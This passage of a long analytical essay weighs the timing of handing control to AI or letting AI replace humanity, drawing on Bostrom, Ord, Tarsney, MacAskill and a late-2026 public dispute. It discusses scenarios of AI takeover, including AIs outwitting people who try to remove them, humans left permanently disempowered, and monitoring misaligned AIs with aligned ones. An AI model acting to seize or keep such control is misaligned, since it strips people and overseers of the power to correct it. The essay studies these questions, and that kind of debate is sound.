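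That yearly death rate of 2.5% is much too high for the near future. Bostrom assumes that death is equally likely in every year, so if people have an average of 40 years left, one in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive are still far from old age. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a delay of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The true answer is somewhat lower than 20, since the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. Still, this simplification is much of the reason the delays in the table are so short.

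The results also change if people care less about distant years. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, the prospect of 1,400 years is worth less than twice the prospect of 40. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then falls from 97% to about 44%. With a 50% risk that declines by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

That 29-year delay disappears if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. But few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and when Bostrom allows for this caution, he gets a delay of about four years.

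### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom then distinguishes the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between building it and fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and launching it today would carry a 50% risk. The risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before deployment is 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": if people could also bring AGI forward, they should build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

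Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. Suppose nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it periodically, with more dangerous systems more likely to fail. In the same scenario, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from about 20% to 17%. In another scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results let people launch early. Bostrom concludes that people should plan how to respond to evidence instead of fixing a date. Defenders of waiting reason the same way, but they have a much longer period in mind.

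He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Developers might move their work to secret projects or less cooperative countries, and a government might exempt its military. A rule against irrevocable handover would face some of these problems too, since a government could secretly let AI run its army. But the rule would not interrupt medical research.

### Objections to counting only living people

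Replying to critics under an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the moral view behind his calculations was correct, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. One critic had objected that, by this reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another pointed out that living people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom thinks concern for children and grandchildren favors delay, while concern for parents and grandparents favors speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He leaves people's desire that the world not end to another analysis.

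Bostrom argues that, among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off should therefore accept a shorter delay than the one that is best on average.

One commenter objected that Bostrom's model contains no outcome worse than death, though a powerful few might align AI with their own wishes and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. This objection matters especially for a handover. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to just under 49%, even when the only alternative to launching now is never launching.

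### How many lives a delay costs

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Both choices are consistent with the numbers, but his estimate of the deaths is too high. He writes that nearly a billion people would die of disease and aging during a decade of delay. At 170,000 a day, deaths from all causes would total about 620 million over the decade. Reaching a billion would require an average of about 274,000 deaths a day.

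With eight billion people alive, each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction saves 80 million lives on average. Each year of delay loses 62 million, so a delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points per year. Someone who expects safety research to achieve this should favor a delay, even if they count only people alive today. Barnett expects much less, because he thinks the risk is already very low and that people make technology safer mainly by using it.

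Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, objected that drugs take many years to test and approve, so an AI that arrived in 2030 might not have much effect on treatment until the early 2040s. This lag affects which people would die because of a delay more than it affects how many. If cures arrive 12 years after AI does, delaying AI by a decade still delays the cures by a decade. The delay would cause fewer deaths only if something else, such as a shortage of laboratories, were holding up the cures and people used the extra time to fix it.

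### Whether the cures depend on a handover

These deaths are not a reason to hurry replacement. In Bostrom's model, the humans who survive get the 1,400-year lives, and he weighs those lives against the disaster of all humans dying. People whom AIs had replaced would not benefit from the medicine. An argument based on the interests of people alive today therefore supports building AI that serves them and opposes replacing them.

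It also fits badly with Shiller's plan, in which humans gradually give way as they die of old age. Even if nobody had another child, half of a population with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would still be alive after about 970 years. A successionist who wants living people to have the cures, and who rules out force, is therefore committed to a wait of many centuries.

A handover is different because humans survive it. If AI could deliver the cures only after people gave it lasting control, each year they spent deciding could result in as many as 62 million more deaths.

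Barnett comes close to arguing for such a connection. A commenter suggested speeding up specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down the language models behind general-purpose AI. Barnett replied that the specialized tools would do much less for human health than general-purpose AI. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks curing cancer or reversing aging will similarly take AI agents that can replace human workers in many kinds of job. Those are also the agents people worry about, and he concludes that nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful.

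This is a good reason to doubt that specialized tools would be enough. But an AI agent that runs a helium plant or a clinical trial is doing a job that someone gave it and can in principle take away. To show that a handover would follow, Barnett would also have to show that people cannot control agents capable enough to do the work.

The risk worth taking under Bostrom's formula depends heavily on this. Suppose that people receive the new medicine while they are still in charge, so they can expect to live 1,400 years either way. If life under AI rule would be no better, no risk is worth taking to bring it about. If it would be twice as good, people should accept a risk of up to 50% if the choice were now or never, but they would also have centuries to reduce that risk.

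Bostrom acknowledges that effective treatments for aging could push the best launch date back considerably. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 80%, the best pause is 2.2 years. If death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI existed, the best pause would be 7.4 years, or 22 years for people who discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. He doubts that death rates will fall that quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach people worldwide. But those obstacles would also delay treatments developed by a superintelligence, unless it could change how societies test and distribute medicine.

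### The handover dispute of late 2026

Between October and December 2026, several writers and AI researchers argued publicly about whether humanity should hand control to AI. Connor Williams wrote in October that support for a handover was mainstream among effective altruists, a movement with considerable influence in AI safety. Scott Alexander, a prominent blogger in Silicon Valley, defended a version of the idea in an essay that Teslo quoted in November. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and he suggested prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". So he supported a handover because he thought such an AI would choose well, not because people needed to surrender control to get its medicine.

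Teslo asks how people could establish that an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under its rule, and how most of humanity would consent. She also found that some people in the industry accept a handover without much enthusiasm. The AI company employee who told her he saw no other option said a handover was not his preferred outcome. He thought nobody could stop superintelligence at this point, and that rule by a benevolent AI was still much better than everyone dying.

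In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) regards handover as a bad solution but has not found a good alternative. Apart from not building superintelligence, every other plan he has seen either involves something worse or would soon fail. He believes most AI companies know how unwelcome a handover would be and have nothing better to offer.

Some researchers think people can stay in control. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, would use aligned AIs to monitor misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon doubts that organizations will stick to their principles. He observed that, whatever their original goals, they end up bringing the machine future about faster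 and giving more of themselves to it.

According to Castro, Amodei responded to the report about Anthropic by distinguishing AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. This distinction bears on whether people can have the cures without a handover. Mowshowitz likewise thinks it obvious that people will leave some decisions to AI, and gives the example of his own coding assistant.

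People disagree about whether Amodei means it. Mowshowitz finds his reply consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing suggests support for a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Even if Amodei is sincere, the distinction may be hard to maintain. An AI that designs a drug is completing a task. If it also sets a country's research priorities and divides up the hospital budget, and ministers stop overruling it because it is nearly always right, it has begun to govern even though no one decided on a handover.

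The cost of postponing a handover depends on which of the following is true.

| What the cures require | Cost of postponing a handover to people alive today |
|---|---|
| AI that people can use while keeping control | No lives, if they go on using it |
| Mostly AI that people can control, but some cures need a superintelligence that would take control | The lives that only superintelligence could save |
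| Superintelligence that would take control | Up to 62 million lives a year |

Nobody in the dispute has shown that the last row is true. AI has already produced major breakthroughs in mathematics while people remained in control, although a proof, unlike a cure, does not need clinical trials or factories. Mowshowitz's argument supports the last row only if the cures need superintelligence, and even then he might be wrong that people could not control it.

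People alive today who are unsure can still calculate what risk to accept. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the last row is true, and that otherwise people get the cures while keeping control. If the choice is between a handover now and none in their lifetimes, the acceptable risk of disaster falls from 97% to a fifth of that, about 19%. They could also reduce their uncertainty by using AI for medicine under human control and watching whether death rates fall. A large enough fall would remove their main reason to hurry. Otherwise, the case for a handover becomes stronger, but many people will have died before anyone finds out.

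## How much of the future a delay loses

Apart from any deaths in the meantime, waiting may leave part of the universe unused. Premise 4 of the argument for waiting is that this loss is only a tiny fraction of cosmic value. Bostrom made the best-known calculation of the loss and arrived at an enormous number of lives, but he concluded that speed matters very little compared with safety.

### Ten trillion lives a second

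Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could be living around stars that are now uninhabited. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimated that it has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. An advanced civilization could build computers around a star, powered by its energy. Bostrom used an estimate that the computers around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans per star.

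| | Simulated people | Biological humans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stars in the Virgo Supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

The calculation assumes that each person lives for about a century, or roughly 3.2 billion seconds. Bostrom rounds the result, 3 × 10²⁸ potential lives lost per second of delay, up to 10²⁹. Even if only biological humans are counted, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

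Even with losses this large, Bostrom concludes that making sure a civilization reaches the stars matters more than getting there quickly, because arriving late loses only a small fraction of the lives that never arriving would lose. If a civilization could use its stars for one billion years, each year of delay would lose one billionth of the total. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain 1% of the total, which is as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

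The number of stars and the number of people per star cancel out of this comparison. If the supercluster held a thousand times as many people, the delay and the failure would each lose a thousand times as many lives. Someone who holds the total view therefore needs only the fraction of the future that a delay loses to choose between speed and safety. Weighing that fraction against the claims of people alive today is harder, and depends on how to compare moral theories.

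Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would end life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could achieve. Replacing humanity with machines that have no experiences would therefore qualify. If waiting made that mistake one percentage point less likely, his figures would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

### Why galaxies move out of reach

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a more exact figure, based on how much of the universe becomes permanently unreachable each year. He puts the loss at about one part in five billion. This amounts to about three galaxies a year, but Ord thinks the relative loss is what matters.

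*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains the physics behind his estimate. Gravity holds small groups of galaxies together, including the Milky Way's group of about 55, but the space between groups is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. A ship bound for a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that widens during the journey. If the galaxy is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, even light that leaves Earth today will never arrive. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

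The boundary closes in by about one light year each year. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the fraction lost is

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. A recent account of the same boundary, in *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2026), agrees with him about where it lies. Both say that the galaxies now crossing it have a redshift of about 1.8, which means that their light reaches Earth with its wavelength stretched to 2.8 times the original. Astronomers will go on seeing these galaxies by light that left them long ago, but nothing that leaves Earth from now on can reach them.

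Ord finds that a delay would lose about the same fraction of the reachable galaxies at any ship speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. But the total depends heavily on speed. Ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships that travel at almost the full speed. If engineers used the waiting time to raise the top speed from 10% to 11% of the speed of light, the reachable volume would grow by a third, enough to make up for more than a billion years of delay.

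Stars also burn their fuel while people wait. The Sun has about five billion years of ordinary burning left, so each year uses about one five-billionth of what remains. Most stars are small, dim red dwarfs, and the smallest will burn for trillions of years. Even if every star burned the same fraction of its remaining fuel each year as the Sun, adding this to the loss from expansion would only double the total. A civilization also might not depend on starlight. According to Ord, stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

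Ord's figures rely on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy accelerating the universe's expansion has a constant density. Measurements fit this model when he wrote, but he warns that they could not rule out alternatives. If the density rose over time, the expansion could tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilization would have much less time. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies ships could reach, and expansion would no longer be a reason to hurry.

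### From one year to a billion

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Same share as one part in |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% | 5 billion |
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 50 million |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| 50 million years | 1% | 100 |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | 5 |

On Ord's figure, one percentage point of safety is therefore worth about 50 million years of delay, five times Bostrom's minimum.

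The same table shows how long people could wait in the worked examples of succession. Someone who is 99.9% sure of a good AI civilization breaks even at a loss of 0.05%, which corresponds to a wait of 2.5 million years. With even odds and an AI civilization that might be worth a thousand times as much as a human-led one, the limit is a loss of 0.1%, or five million years. On these figures, the loss of galaxies would not be a reason to replace humanity this century, though the risk of a catastrophe during the wait might be.

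Waiting also causes the full loss only if nobody settles space before people choose whether to let AI replace humanity. If a human-led civilization sent out ships during the wait, it would reach galaxies that would otherwise be lost. It could still postpone the choice, as long as it did not leave those galaxies to AI crews for good.

### If another civilization gets there first

Ord's table describes a universe with no other civilizations. Bostrom had already noted that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that others won't have settled much of it before humans arrive. Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson considered such rivals in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their "loud" aliens spread through space and visibly change the regions they occupy.

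A race for territory makes delay more expensive. Suppose that rivals are spreading toward Earth from every direction, at the same speed as human ships, and that the two sides would meet in a billion years if humans left today. If humans leave a year later, they and the rivals each cover half of the ground that humans would have covered in that year. The human region therefore ends half a year's travel closer to Earth on every side. Ignoring cosmic expansion, its volume shrinks by

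3 × (0.5 ÷ 1 billion) = 1 ÷ 670 million

That is more than seven times Ord's figure, but a one-percentage-point gain in safety would still justify a delay of up to almost seven million years. If the two sides would meet in only 10 million years, the same gain would justify a delay of up to about 67,000 years. A century's delay would lose 1% only if the two sides met within about 15,000 years, which would require the rivals to be in the Milky Way already.

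Seeing no rival civilizations in the sky is only weak evidence that none are on their way. Ord calculates that a civilization spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when its first light reached us. A faster one would give even less warning.

Even so, on the total view, the universe is no worse if rivals fill the territory they take with lives as good as the ones that humans or their AI successors would have created there. If rivals would leave it empty or fill it with suffering, there is a reason to get there first. Nobody knows which is more likely.

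### If civilization ends on a fixed date

A delay can lose time as well as galaxies. If something beyond anyone's control, such as the death of the last stars, will end civilization on a fixed date, starting to expand a year later leaves it one year less at the height of its powers. But if a civilization destroys itself with a technology it always invents a certain time after it starts to expand, starting a year later also postpones the end by a year, so no time is lost.

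The difference is the subject of Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which represents the future as a curve of value over time. The total value is the area under the curve, and a delay moves the curve to the right. Let *v*₀ be the value created in a year today, *v*₁ the value created in a year at the end, and *d* the length of a short delay in years. His formulas then give

- with a fixed end, a loss of (*v*₁ − *v*₀) × *d*
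- with an end that moves by the same amount, a gain of *v*₀ × *d*

The gain comes from extra years of life at today's level, before the rest of history proceeds as it would have anyway. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares the reverse case, where faster progress also brings the end closer, to skipping a good early track on an album. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

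If civilization soon reaches a high level and stays there until a fixed end, the fraction lost is roughly the delay divided by the length of the future. With a million years left, about the lifespan of a typical species, a delay of a century loses 0.01% and a delay of 10,000 years loses 1%. With 500 million years left, by which time the brightening Sun could make Earth uninhabitable, a delay of 10,000 years loses 0.002%. If the fixed end is less than about five billion years away, a delay loses more through lost time than through galaxies moving out of reach.

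The loss is also greater if most of the value comes in a short period at the end. If the final years were a hundred times as good as the average year, a century of delay in a million-year future would lose about 1% of the total value. Ord mentions such a short peak in value as one of the few cases in which speeding up progress could do more good than reducing risk.

Nobody knows which kind of end to expect, but even a small chance of a fixed end can make delay a loss on average. According to Ord, if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, faster progress is worthwhile when the chance of a fixed end is more than 10%. If they are a billion times as good, as they might be in a civilization spanning galaxies, a chance of one in a billion is enough. Still, the average loss cannot be larger than it would be if the end were certain to be fixed.

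Ord's moving end also depends on all kinds of progress slowing down together. If people postponed only AI succession, they would keep developing other technologies, including weapons. A human-made catastrophe might then still arrive on its original date, in which case the delay would lose time even though humans had caused the end.

In a comment on Ord's chapter, the philosopher William MacAskill raised the possibility that a civilization has a fixed stock of resources instead of a yearly flow. The pace of history would then not affect the total, and the only loss from a delay would be the resources that disappeared in the meantime. A civilization might even have a reason to save its stock, because the energy a computer needs to erase information falls with temperature, and Ord notes that the universe will keep cooling for more than a trillion years. He treats the potential savings as an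 upper limit, because it may not be possible to build computers that work in such cold. Other researchers dispute the strategy, but ten thousand years of deliberation would hardly matter to a civilization that planned to wait a trillion years before using most of its energy.

### If the danger never passes

This section has so far assumed that the future will be long enough for Earth's descendants to reach other galaxies. Many people who worry about existential risk expect such a long future because they think humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against this hypothesis. If he is right and the risk stays high, the expected future is short and any delay takes up a larger share of it.

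Suppose that the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, whoever is in charge. Civilization would then last about 450 more years on average, and a century of delay would lose 20% of the expected value of what comes after it. Safety would also be worth much less. Removing all the risk for one century would add only a century to civilization's expected life, because the risk would then return to 20%.

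Such a civilization would have almost no cosmic future to lose. Its chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be about one in five billion, and even light would cross only a small part of the Milky Way in that time. Under permanent danger, a delay therefore loses a much larger fraction of the future because the expected future is much smaller. An advocate of replacement could no longer argue that a delay puts billions of galaxies at risk, and the claims of people alive today would be a much larger part of what is at stake.

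It is hard to judge whether the danger will pass. Ord expects that a civilization with many independent settlements would survive disasters better, much as a species outlives any one of its members. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney responds to this kind of reasoning by arguing that settling space protects people from asteroids and volcanoes but much less from engineered diseases or hostile AI. He adds that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined today's most worrying risks, so later technology may bring new ones.

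### If later events cancel the choice

Tarsney mainly studies a broader problem, which is that an action today affects the far future only until a "nullifying event", one that leaves the world in the same state whether or not the action was taken. For example, people might prevent extinction this century, only for a war to destroy civilization 5,000 years later. Or humanity might die out and another species might build a civilization in its place. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that an action still makes a difference after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*).

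To see how much this matters, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health program that gives people 10,000 more years of healthy life. The other is work on existential risk, which he assumes would raise the chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. In his main model, survivors then settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. Reducing existential risk does more good if *r* is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. If people never leave the Solar System, it does more good only if *r* is below about one event in 83 million years.

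The effect of delay follows from Tarsney's formula, though he does not calculate it. Starting to settle space *d* years later multiplies the expected value of the settlements by *e*^(−*rd*), so for small values of *r*, each year of delay loses about a fraction *r* of that value. A constant risk of extinction and a constant discount rate have the same effect. The table compares these effects with Ord's figure for lost galaxies.

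| Yearly loss | Lost in 100 years | Lost in 10,000 years | Delay that loses 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 5 billion (Ord's lost galaxies) | 0.000002% | 0.0002% | 50 million years |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1 million years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 7,400 (Tarsney's threshold) | 1.3% | 74% | 74 years |
| 1 in 450 (20% risk per century) | 20% | nearly all | 4.5 years |
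| 3% (a common discount rate) | 95% | nearly all | 4 months |

For AI succession, a nullifying event would be anything after which it no longer mattered whether humans or AIs had been in charge. Barnett claims that humans will lose control sooner or later, which would be such an event. If such an event is likely within a few thousand years, a century of delay takes up a noticeable part of the period that the choice can affect. But a mistaken replacement would then matter less too, because its effects would end.

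The true rate is very uncertain. Tarsney thinks it is below one in 100 years but sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that civilization would last as long as the stars. This uncertainty favors waiting, because almost all of the expected value lies in futures where the rate is low. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the rate is one in 10,000 years and a 0.1% chance that it is one in 100 million years. In Tarsney's model, reducing existential risk is more than 100 billion times as valuable at the lower rate, so the stable future accounts for nearly all of the expected value even though it is unlikely. A century of delay loses only about 0.0001% of that future.

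Many people distrust decisions that depend on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and Tarsney shares some of this concern. If we ignore the 0.1% chance, the expected future lasts about 10,000 years, and a century of delay loses 1% of it. In the earlier example with a 95% chance that the AI civilization is good, the break-even loss of 2.6% would still allow a wait of about 260 years.

Even that figure leaves out the value of people's lives during the wait. This value hardly matters when the future contains billions of galaxies, but it does when the future is short. If life during the wait is as good as the human-led future in the example, the limit rises to about 540 years. At even odds there is no limit, because replacing humanity now would be no better on average than keeping humans in charge.

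### If later lives count for less

Economists usually discount future benefits, and Ord considers their reasons one at a time. Money does less good for richer people, so it is reasonable to discount payments to a wealthier future generation, but this does not mean that their lives matter less. Another reason is that nobody may be around to enjoy the benefit, but the chance of extinction already accounts for that. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Most moral philosophers reject this, and Ord cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to someone else.

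Bostrom says some discounting would not change his conclusion that leaving stars unused is an enormous loss. Discounting affects his comparison of speed with safety much more. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one percentage point of safety is worth about one year of delay. For that point to still be worth 10 million years, the rate could be no more than about one part in a billion a year.

Discounting at ordinary rates also removes the reason to hurry towards distant galaxies. At 3% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now counts for about one seven-trillionth of a life today, and most of the reachable galaxies are billions of light years away, so nobody could live there for billions of years. Someone who discounts at that rate may still want AI soon for the sake of people alive now, although discounting often lengthened the best delay in Bostrom's 2026 model as well.

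## Which choices can be undone

As humanity waits, some galaxies move permanently out of reach. That loss is very small, but waiting could cause larger ones. The argument for waiting assumes that replacement can't be undone and that postponing it keeps the choice open. Both assumptions need checking, because successors might be able to restore some of what a replacement ended, and people who wait could lose the choice in several ways.

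### What a replacement would end

If AIs killed everyone, those people would be gone for good. The AIs might scan human brains first and rebuild the minds later, but it is unclear whether the rebuilt minds would be the same people. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay predicting that AIs will probably leave humans alive but powerless, thought such a copy would be more like a twin. Shiller's gradual replacement avoids this loss because nobody dies early.

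The human species might be easier to recover. Another comment in the same discussion describes a scenario in which everyone now living is killed, but a superintelligence keeps human genetic data and Internet archives and could bring humanity back when that was convenient. The first new humans would be born into a society of AIs pretending to be people. Someone who holds the total view could regard this as an interruption in human history, but on a person-affecting view it would do nothing for the people who had died. Shiller's small surviving communities would make recovery simpler still, but humans would not regain control of the world in either case.

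A handover of control to AI becomes final when people lose the power to change the arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI and temporary delegation do not qualify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at higher ones. A city with self-driving taxis no longer controls the driving, but it keeps higher-level control as long as it can stop using the software.

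Humans might lose the power to take back control from AI gradually, without any catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) treats an AI takeover as irreversible because AI's abilities grow so much faster than human ones. If this is right, taking back control becomes harder every year. A government might be able to dismiss its AI administrators after one year, but find after 20 that no human knows how to do their jobs and that the AIs can outwit anyone who tries to remove them. Humans could then recover control only if the AIs allowed it.

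### Whether successors would have more options than humans

A successionist can answer that replacing humanity would create more options than it removed. People today cannot revive the mammoth, travel to another star or redesign their own minds. An advanced AI civilization might do all of these things, and could bring back humans too. On this argument, AIs would also have the intelligence and knowledge that Bostrom wants civilization to gain before it settles its future.

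The difficulty with undoing a replacement is that the AIs would have to choose to do it. In the earlier example with even odds, suppose the AIs had a 50% chance of restoring the human-led future, worth 1, if their own civilization turned out to be worth 0 instead of 2. Replacing humanity now would then be worth 1.25 instead of 1, and the break-even loss would fall from 33% to 17%. The possibility of reversal therefore weakens the case for waiting. But replacement would match waiting without losses, which is worth 1.5, only if the AIs were certain to restore humans whenever that was the better outcome.

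AIs that have replaced humanity are least likely to return control when it matters most, because AIs that create nothing of value probably do not care about what humans value. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about survival. It suggests that AIs trained on human writing may care about humanity a little, enough to keep humans alive in comfort, since this would use only a tiny share of the AIs' resources. They would be less likely to return control of the galaxies, because matter is scarce even for a superintelligence. One commenter thought the predicted balance was fragile, because humans would die out if the AIs cared slightly less, and the AIs would share power if they cared slightly more.

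Successors might also be less likely than humans to change their minds. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that death has always limited how long any set of values could rule, because each generation differs from the last. Digital minds could live indefinitely, copy themselves exactly, keep their own beliefs from changing and design their descendants to agree with them. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to end up dominating all others, leaving no competing goals among the AIs in charge. Such a civilization could be far more capable than humans but never want to change what it does.

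### How one human regime could become permanent

Humans could use the same technologies to make their own rule permanent. MacAskill adopts a definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Rulers who could give up power but never will are therefore an example of lock-in.

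According to MacAskill's summary of that paper, a world government could make a constitution last indefinitely as follows:

1. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. It gives that AGI authority over the army and the police, which also consist of AIs and robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working versions have not drifted from their purpose.

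MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for ten years and use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each period after that. They would then have about a 90% chance of holding power forever.

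Medicine that let people live for 1,400 years would help those alive today survive a long wait, but it could also keep dictators alive for as long. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies.

Space settlement could also be hard to undo, even with human crews. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, the first group to claim it might keep it forever. MacAskill thinks this could happen soon after superintelligence arrives. He estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

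He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The figure is his own judgment, but the mechanisms he describes give serious reason to doubt that leaving humans in charge leaves the future open.

AI could also keep a handover reversible by enforcing a constitution that forbids anyone to give AIs irrevocable control, or that ends every handover after 50 years unless humans renew it. This would work only if the AI stayed loyal for as long as that rule was needed. People who trusted an AI that much would no longer have one of their main reasons for waiting.

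### Permanent bans and actors who go ahead alone

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a short moratorium on AI might become a lasting ban without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who plans to enter cold water but balks every time the moment comes. This could happen even if each person is consistent. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, they may prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may later prefer the same.

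Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one country dominated the world or an international body had wide discretion over timing. But competition also makes it more likely that someone goes ahead while others wait. Growiec and Prettner explain that a company that keeps slow human decision-makers may lose business to one that doesn't. They think armies perhaps face the strongest pressure, because a weapon that has to wait for human approval reacts more slowly.

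A single actor might be able to end a wait that everyone else keeps to. If ten governments and companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of starting a handover that spreads to the whole world, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 63%.

Measures that prevent AI from replacing humanity also make a permanent ban on its development more likely. If the leading AI company pauses on its own, the pause is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up, but it cannot stop anyone else. A strictly enforced worldwide prohibition could stop everyone, but it would leave no country where development could continue, and Bostrom fears that the enforcement system might eventually become totalitarian. A rule against irrevocably handing control to AI would reduce some of these dangers but would still have to be enforced.

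### When acting and waiting both have permanent effects

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, modeled the conflict that the OECD chapter describes, between spending that society cannot recover and pollution damage that it cannot undo. The irrecoverable spending is a reason to wait for more information, while the irreversible damage is a reason to act early.

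In his basic model, the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the policy as soon as the expected harm it would prevent equals its cost. Pindyck finds that society should wait until the harm exceeds the cost by a factor of *γ*/(*γ* − 1). If the harm is as likely to grow as to shrink, so that it has no average trend,

*γ* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/*σ*²)

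where *r* is the discount rate and *σ* measures how much the harm fluctuates in a year. With a discount rate of 4% and fluctuations of 20%, *γ* is 2 and so is the factor. Society should then act only when the policy would prevent twice as much harm as it costs.

Greater uncertainty led to more delay throughout Pindyck's models, even when the pollution never dissipated. Adopting the policy commits society to all of its future costs, while a little more delay adds only a little more pollution. Replacing humanity would likewise settle the whole future at once, while another year of waiting adds one year of risk. Pindyck's assumption of complete irreversibility is more realistic for replacement than for environmental policy, where he notes it may be extreme because society may be able to recover some of the costs.

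Pollution builds up gradually, but a war could destroy both the human future and the AI one in a day. Pindyck mentions a model by Narain and Fisher in which a catastrophe can permanently end all welfare, and he says the uncertainty in that model only raises the effective discount rate. A constant background risk also raises that rate, so whether people should wait depends on how large the risk is.

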